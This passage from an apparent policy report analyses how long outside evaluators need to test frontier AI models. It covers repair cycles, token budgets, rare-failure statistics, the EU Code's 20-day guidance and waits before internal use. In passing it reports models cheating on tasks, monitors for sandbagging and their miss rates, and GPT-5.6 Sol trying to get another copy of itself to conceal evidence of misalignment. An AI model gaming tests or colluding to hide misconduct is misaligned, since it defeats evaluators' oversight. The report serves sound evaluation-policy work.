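A simple formula shows how many rounds of METR's repair cycle fit into a window. If *S* is the number of days for set-up, *L* the length of the longest run, *R* the time for reading and repairs, and *n* the number of rounds, the total time is

*T* = *S* + *n* × (*L* + *R*)

Suppose set-up takes two working days, the longest run one day, and reading and repairs two days. These numbers are invented, though METR does estimate that the runs behind one of its time horizons should take about a day. Counting only complete rounds, testers would get this far:

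| Situation | *S* | *L* | *R* | Rounds in one week (5 days) | Rounds in four weeks (20 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Extra staff halve the reading time | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Testers finish set-up before access | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Set-up and reading take no time at all | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

In the starting case, testers can complete six times as many rounds in four times as many days, because they set up only once. Extra staff and early preparation together make room for a second round in the week, but neither is enough alone. Even if set-up and reading took no time, the testers would complete only five rounds in a week, fewer than they would in four weeks without help.

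More computing power lets testers run all the tasks at once, but it doesn't shorten the longest run. A slow connection to the model, such as METR had with o1-preview, can lengthen every run.

Reading runs is easier to speed up, either by adding people or by using software. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor cut the number of runs that staff had to check for cheating from 385 to 27. If a run takes half an hour to read, this reduced the work from about 190 hours to less than 14. The risk is that nobody sees what the monitor misses. The monitor caught 95% of the cases of cheating that METR had already found in other models. A monitor that METR used to look for sandbagging caught only 79% of artificial examples.

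A developer can also save days by answering evaluators' questions quickly. In the same evaluation, METR waited five days for OpenAI to answer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, as companies in other industries do for outside assessments.

An evaluation may need only one round instead of six if the model closely resembles the previous one, but a single round will miss any fault that another fault hides, as in METR's work on GPT-4o.

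### Runs that could take days

The duration of the longest run matters more as tasks get longer. UK AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks. If a model wrote that many tokens one after another at 100 tokens a second, a single attempt would take about 11.6 days, too long to finish in a one-week testing window.

This is an upper limit, and probably far above the real time. McFadyen and colleagues explain that UK AISI's budgets count everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. An agent usually rereads its earlier work at each step, so the same text can count toward the budget hundreds of times. A model can also read text much faster than write it.

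More realistically, the agent might read 65,000 tokens at each step and write 2,000 new ones. A budget of 100 million tokens then allows about 1,500 steps and 3 million tokens of new text, which takes a little over 8 hours to write at the same speed. If the agent also waits an average of 30 seconds per step for commands to finish, the whole attempt takes about 21 hours. A slow network scan could make it longer, but it would still finish well within a week.

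UK AISI's costs also suggest that most of the tokens were cheap, reread text. Every attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost less than $60, so an attempt that used all 50 million tokens cost less than $1.20 per million. Developers usually charged far more than that for newly written text from a frontier model.

Longer tasks could still make a one-week window too short for a single run. UK AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens to do work that takes a person an hour, and billions to do a week's work. It cites an Epoch AI test in which models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch and a recent model used up to a billion tokens. With the same mix of reading, writing and waiting as before, a billion tokens would take nearly nine days. More chips would let testers make many such attempts at once, but each would still take that long unless the developer could make the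 model run faster or the agent could divide the work among several copies.

Testers can try to save time by replacing one long attempt with several short ones, but whether this works depends on the task. On TerminalBench, splitting the largest budget into ten attempts raised the average score from 66% to 72%. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting began to help only at total budgets of 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also tended to gain less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though only 12 tasks were tested.

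Testers can decide when to stop by using cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. It usually falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, then rises as more of the money goes to attempts that are already hopeless. Stopping at the lowest point is sensible for estimating what an attack would normally cost, but it may be too early for finding the most a model can do, since a well-funded attacker might keep going.

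### Counting rare failures

Money can speed up the measurement of rare failures almost without limit, because the runs are independent and can be done at the same time. If a model fails in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails less than about 1% of the time. At UK AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, those runs would cost $3,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 runs and $300,000, but it wouldn't take any more days.

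METR's search for sandbagging by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much smaller. It found no sign of sandbagging in 81 transcripts, which by this formula puts the rate below about 3.6%. Even that figure overstates what the search can rule out, because the transcripts came from several tests and two checkpoints. METR hoped to examine the reasoning in all its main runs in future evaluations, which would depend more on extra computing power and better monitoring software than on extra weeks.

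OpenAI can measure much smaller rates with its deployment simulation. The company forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of GPT-5.5's replies to 0.07% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. By a standard formula for comparing two rates, detecting a change this small four times out of five takes roughly 185,000 replies from each model. People couldn't label that many in a few days, so OpenAI uses software to label replies, but the company warns that the labels may be less precise for rare behavior.

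Labeling mistakes weaken the result. If a monitor catches only 79% of failures, 300 runs without a flag put the true failure rate below about 1.3% instead of 1%. Testers can make up for missed failures with more runs, but this doesn't work for unrealistic tests, because a model that recognizes a test in one run will probably recognize it in the others.

A single failure can also make a quick test slow. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises only to about 1.6%, but someone has to find out what happened and whether it could lead to serious harm. That may require a new test, a repair and another round of runs.

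### Three METR evaluations compared

METR's evaluations of three OpenAI models seem to offer a way to compare the effects of time and access:

| | o1-preview (2024) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 6 with the model, 14 including an earlier version | 10 to a preliminary report, about two weeks in all | Not published |
| Model access | Both versions of the model, and the smaller o1-mini | Two checkpoints, with visible reasoning | Final checkpoint, raw chain of thought and a version without refusals |
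| Information from OpenAI | None listed in the system card | Answers to a checklist, and confidential information related to METR's forecast | Answers to a risk questionnaire, a guide to Codex and reports of internal incidents |
| Conclusion | No confident upper limit on the model's abilities | A low-risk, incremental improvement | No robust measurement, but probably not significantly beyond the best existing models |

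METR had the most access to the model it found hardest to measure, but too much else changed between the evaluations to tell how much access matters. The models, METR's tasks, its experience and the questions it was asking were all different. It wanted an upper limit for o1-preview, which is harder to establish than the comparison with GPT-5 that it mainly needed for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The number of days is also hard to interpret. METR has not published it for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2024, according to OpenAI, METR received o1-mini two days after the early version of o1-preview, and o1-preview itself six days after that. METR therefore had three models to test in 14 days, and the dates don't show how many hours it spent on each. The table covers only three evaluations, and at least five things changed between them, so it can't show which changes mattered.

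METR's explanations of its difficulties are more useful than the comparison. With o1-preview, it would have benefited from more time for repairs or enough access to fine-tune the model a little. With GPT-5.6 Sol, its main problems were cheating and a shortage of long tasks, so it mostly needed better tasks before the testing period began.

Some of what METR learned could only have come from OpenAI. For its forecast from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had to guess how long before release OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally. It assumed 60 days, and confidential information from OpenAI later made it more confident in the limit it had set. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Outside testers might have provoked similar behavior in the finished model, but testing it would not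 have revealed the earlier incidents inside the company.

A controlled experiment could separate the effects of days, people and access. Researchers could hide abilities in open-weight models, as in the auditing games, and give every team 40 person-days to find them. Some teams would have eight people for five days, and others would have two people for twenty days. Half the teams of each size could fine-tune the models, and the rest could only send prompts. Teams differ in skill, so the researchers would need several teams in each group.

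If the large teams found as much in five days as the small ones did in twenty, an evaluator could make up for a short window by assigning more people. If the teams that could fine-tune found much more whether they had five days or twenty, better access would help more than extra days. The researchers should make some of the abilities visible only after two or three rounds of repairs, because calendar time should matter most for finding those.

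## Whether a minimum number of days is a good rule

A regulator might prefer a minimum number of days even if skilled work and deep access matter more, because days are easier to check than a tester's skill. The European Union already suggests 20 business days for most tests of severe risks. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a different kind of time rule, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. How much such rules help depends on when the required period starts and what people do during it.

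### What the EU Code asks for

In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign and use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models on the EU market, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the code's signatories.

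Signatories have to complete a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. For the tests in that assessment, they make these commitments:

| Subject | What signatories commit to | Where they have discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | State-of-the-art methods that at least match what relevant attackers could do and how customers will probably use the model | Which methods count as state of the art |
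| Access | Adequate access, including activations, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | They provide these "as appropriate" and can weigh the security risks |
| Staff | Teams with technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD or three years of relevant work | The qualifications are only indicative |
| Computing power | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, with engineers to fix bugs and refusals | What counts as adequate |
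| Time | Enough to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyze the results | 20 business days is an example |

The exact wording is that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods. A signatory can therefore take less time by arguing that the risk is unusual or the method is routine. The period also includes designing and debugging the tests, which testers can partly do before they get the model, so a company might argue that ten days of preparation and ten days of access add up to 20.

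The same commitment covers the company's own evaluation teams, which may have worked with earlier checkpoints for months. Signatories must also give outside evaluators adequate time, but a one-week window would not by itself prove a breach. A regulator would have to show that a week was too short for that particular test. This takes expertise, and the lead drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

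Signatories can do without outside evaluators in two situations. In one, they searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. They must then account for the extra uncertainty.

The other is that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one whose risks the company has already found acceptable. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, the company must not know of any other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

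This exemption lets companies skip a full outside evaluation for minor updates, but it depends heavily on the benchmarks, which may be too easy to reveal differences between the two models. Companies also only have to consider differences they know about, so one that looks less closely may find it easier to qualify. The Code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for this kind of uncertainty, but doesn't specify how wide.

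### Outside testing since August 2025

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, applies the same figure more narrowly. As quoted by miclchen, it describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems". This wording fits METR's experience with o1-preview and implies that testers may need less time for a model that closely resembles its predecessor.

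Few outside evaluators are known to have had 20 business days since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Most of the published figures are in calendar days, so the table converts them to weekdays, ignoring public holidays:

| Model | Tester | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 17 up to the preliminary results, 20 up to the day before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 5 before launch day |
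| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 9 up to the preliminary findings |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 6, if the reported 8 days include a weekend |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 |

Whether testing meets a 20-business-day minimum can depend on when the count ends. METR had GPT-5 for exactly 20 weekdays before release, but it shared its preliminary results three weekdays earlier. Its testing would meet the minimum if the count ended at release, but not if it ended when METR shared those results. The private firms that tested GPT-5.6 probably had more than 20 business days, but only to test its safeguards.

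### Waiting before internal use

A minimum testing period before release comes too late to address the risks of internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that thieves could steal a powerful model's weights even if nobody is using it. It calls for earlier tests and for forecasting a model's capabilities before it is trained.

One way to apply a time limit earlier is to delay internal use. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed requiring developers to file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the weights, and it changes if even one weight changes. After filing, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of calendar days had passed. Legislators would set the number, starting at 10 and possibly rising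 to 90 as problems become harder to find in short tests.

The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter another model that was already doing damage.

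Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking training too, but thought developers would respond by saving fewer checkpoints for testing. Delaying training could also let improved methods accumulate, making progress faster once it resumed. If a developer filed a new checkpoint every week under a 10-day wait, the newest one its staff could use would be between 10 and 17 days old. The rule would therefore keep internal use slightly behind training without stopping either.

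Anthropic has adopted a narrower wait of 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It may lengthen the wait over time. Its chief executive recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, which is more than four times as long.

The purpose also differs from that of a testing window. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists speed limits on AI self-improvement as one of five elements for legislation, separately from testing and auditing. He wants to prevent a cycle in which each model quickly builds a better one. A wait can slow that cycle even if nobody tests anything during it. But 14 days include 10 business days, as many as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, so evaluators could do useful work if they got access at the start.

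A minimum wait may do little to slow AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested several waits in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 14-day wait postponed superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait postponed it by about 126 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. These figures depend on a speculative forecasting model, but the reasoning seems sound as long as successive AI models are close in ability.

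A limit on computing power might slow research sooner than a wait would. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider capping the share of a company's computing power that it can spend on improving capabilities. They tentatively rate caps as equal to or slightly better than waits, and would ideally combine the two. For testing, though, a wait has the advantage of giving evaluators time to examine a model before staff depend on it.

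Neither version of the wait would necessarily have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. Under annawang's proposal, safety testing can start on the first day, and Anthropic's version covers only research on better models. Developers would also need strict containment for the tests.

Waiting periods for internal use are also harder to check than those for public releases. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but an auditor needs the company's records to know when its staff started using one. The hash shows that a checkpoint existed on a certain date, but not that nobody used it. Embedded evaluators might be able to check whether anyone did by comparing the hashes with records of which models ran on the company's computers.

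### What a minimum can protect

The best argument for a fixed minimum is that testers have little bargaining power over a release date. With a guaranteed 20 business days, Apollo Research could at least have planned some of the experiments it wanted for Claude Opus 4.6, and UK AISI could have planned some of the tests it could not finish on GPT-6 Astra. Both could also have booked outside experts without knowing exactly when the final model would arrive.

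A shared minimum would also reduce the commercial cost of careful testing. If one company gives evaluators four weeks and its competitor gives them three days, the careful company may lose customers. If both have to wait four weeks, the delay puts the careful company at less of a disadvantage. This works only if the rule covers the main competitors, so voluntary codes are weaker here than laws.

A company's own staff can also use extra time productively. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that this helped the company move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is little indication of how serious the issues were, and the delay was much longer than the 14-day wait. Still, the example suggests that staff have useful safety work to do when a deadline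 is pushed back, if managers assign them to it.

### Idle days, new checkpoints and small updates

A developer could meet a minimum number of days but provide a slow connection, answer questions late, or withhold the version without refusals until the last week. A five-day wait for answers, like the one METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, could use up a quarter of a 20-day window if the testers had nothing else to do. An auditor could look for idle time by checking how much testers ran the model each day, but some of the testers' best work, such as reading transcripts, doesn't involve running it.

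Changes to the model during the window cause a different problem. If each change restarts a 20-day clock, a developer that improves its model every week can never release it. If changes don't restart the clock, testers may spend most of the window on a version that won't be released.

annawang suggests that the clock could start at a checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar / representative" to the final one. That is a sensible compromise, but someone has to measure the similarity. An automated test suite could compare the two checkpoints within a day or so, and testers could then repeat only the work that the change might affect. A change to the safeguards would require new jailbreak tests but probably not a new study of what novices can do with the model.

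Strict minimums also waste time on small updates. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for nine weekdays, and extending that to 20 would probably have changed little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes a more flexible practice in which developers choose the timing and depth of outside testing for each model. Light checks may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold. But this practice lets a company with a release date to meet decide how much testing is enough.

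Longer windows could also overload the few qualified evaluators. Suppose 15 companies, the top of the drafters' range, each release four models a year that need testing. An evaluator that spent four weeks on every model would average about 4.6 evaluations at once (60 × 4 / 52), compared with about 1.2 if it spent one week on each. If it had enough staff for only two at once, it would have to turn down more than half the models under a four-week minimum. Reserving the full 20 days for large jumps in capability would make better use of evaluators' time.

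### Rules about effort, access and evidence

Regulators could instead specify the work testers do, the access they get or the evidence they report. The table compares these rules with a minimum number of days:

| What the rule fixes | How an auditor could check it | How a developer could meet it without good testing |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Compare the hash and access records with the release date | Leave testers waiting |
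| Effort | Read the logs, then have a second team try to get more from the model | Log many hours of poor work |
| Access | Ask evaluators what they received and try the tools they were promised | Give access too late to use it |
| Evidence | Repeat selected tests and check whether the results support the conclusion | Choose easy tests or leave out unfavorable runs |

An effort rule could, for example, require testers to keep raising the token budget until another doubling adds less than two percentage points to the score, instead of setting a number of hours. On UK AISI's illustrative curve, where each fivefold increase adds 12.5 points, a doubling adds about 5.4. A test that stopped at 50 million tokens would therefore fail the rule if the trend continued, even if the testers had worked for a month. The auditor could check compliance by doubling the budget on a sample of tasks.

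Skill with scaffolds and prompts is harder to audit this way. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that developers file cryptographic commitments for their checkpoints, scaffolds and other elicitation tools. These commitments fix the contents without revealing them, so a second team could later start from exactly the same setup. If that team quickly got much higher scores, the original testers had probably done too little elicitation, however many hours they logged.

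Access is the easiest of these alternatives to check. The evaluator can publish a list of what it asked for and what it received, as OpenAI's agreement with Transluce allows. If the rule requires fine-tuning access, the evaluator can confirm that it works by training the model on some harmless examples. Charnock and colleagues' access levels combine such a checklist with a minimum number of days.

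Rules about evidence come closest to giving a regulator the information it needs. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to explain why they built a test, what it examines and where its results apply. A regulator could also require evaluators to report token budgets, failed elicitation attempts, uncertainty ranges and unfinished tests. It could then tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a short test.

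Someone has to check those reports. The Frontier Model Forum describes some reviews that repeat tests whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold, and others that examine whether a test measures the right ability. Repeating a test can reveal faults in how someone ran it, which reviewing the design alone can't, but it takes time and computing power and usually requires a nearly identical model.

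Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently can't confirm that the model they use is the one that evaluators tested, or that the published transcripts are complete. Tang proposes storing an identical copy of the released model and opening it once public models exceed it on every tracked risk. People could then check the hash and the transcripts. Until then, mathematical proofs could show, without revealing the stored model's weights, that it produced particular outputs.

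Those proofs would not show whether the developer had chosen the right tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes wider audits that draw on non-public information and cover models that developers use internally. It also proposes grading how much assurance an audit provides, so that readers don't mistake a quick review for a thorough one.

A regulator could combine a minimum number of days with a rule about test results. Models with large jumps in capability would get at least 20 business days of testing by default, and minor updates would get less if an outside evaluator agreed that they were minor. The developer could release a model sooner if the evaluator had finished the required tests. If the developer released it with tests unfinished, it would have to treat the model as having crossed the danger threshold on each of those tests and apply the matching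 safeguards.

This would give developers a reason to answer questions quickly and provide good access, since both would help testers finish. It would work less well for a company that already applies its strongest safeguards, because an unfinished test would have no consequences for it. In that case, the regulator would need the power to delay the release until the evaluators finished.
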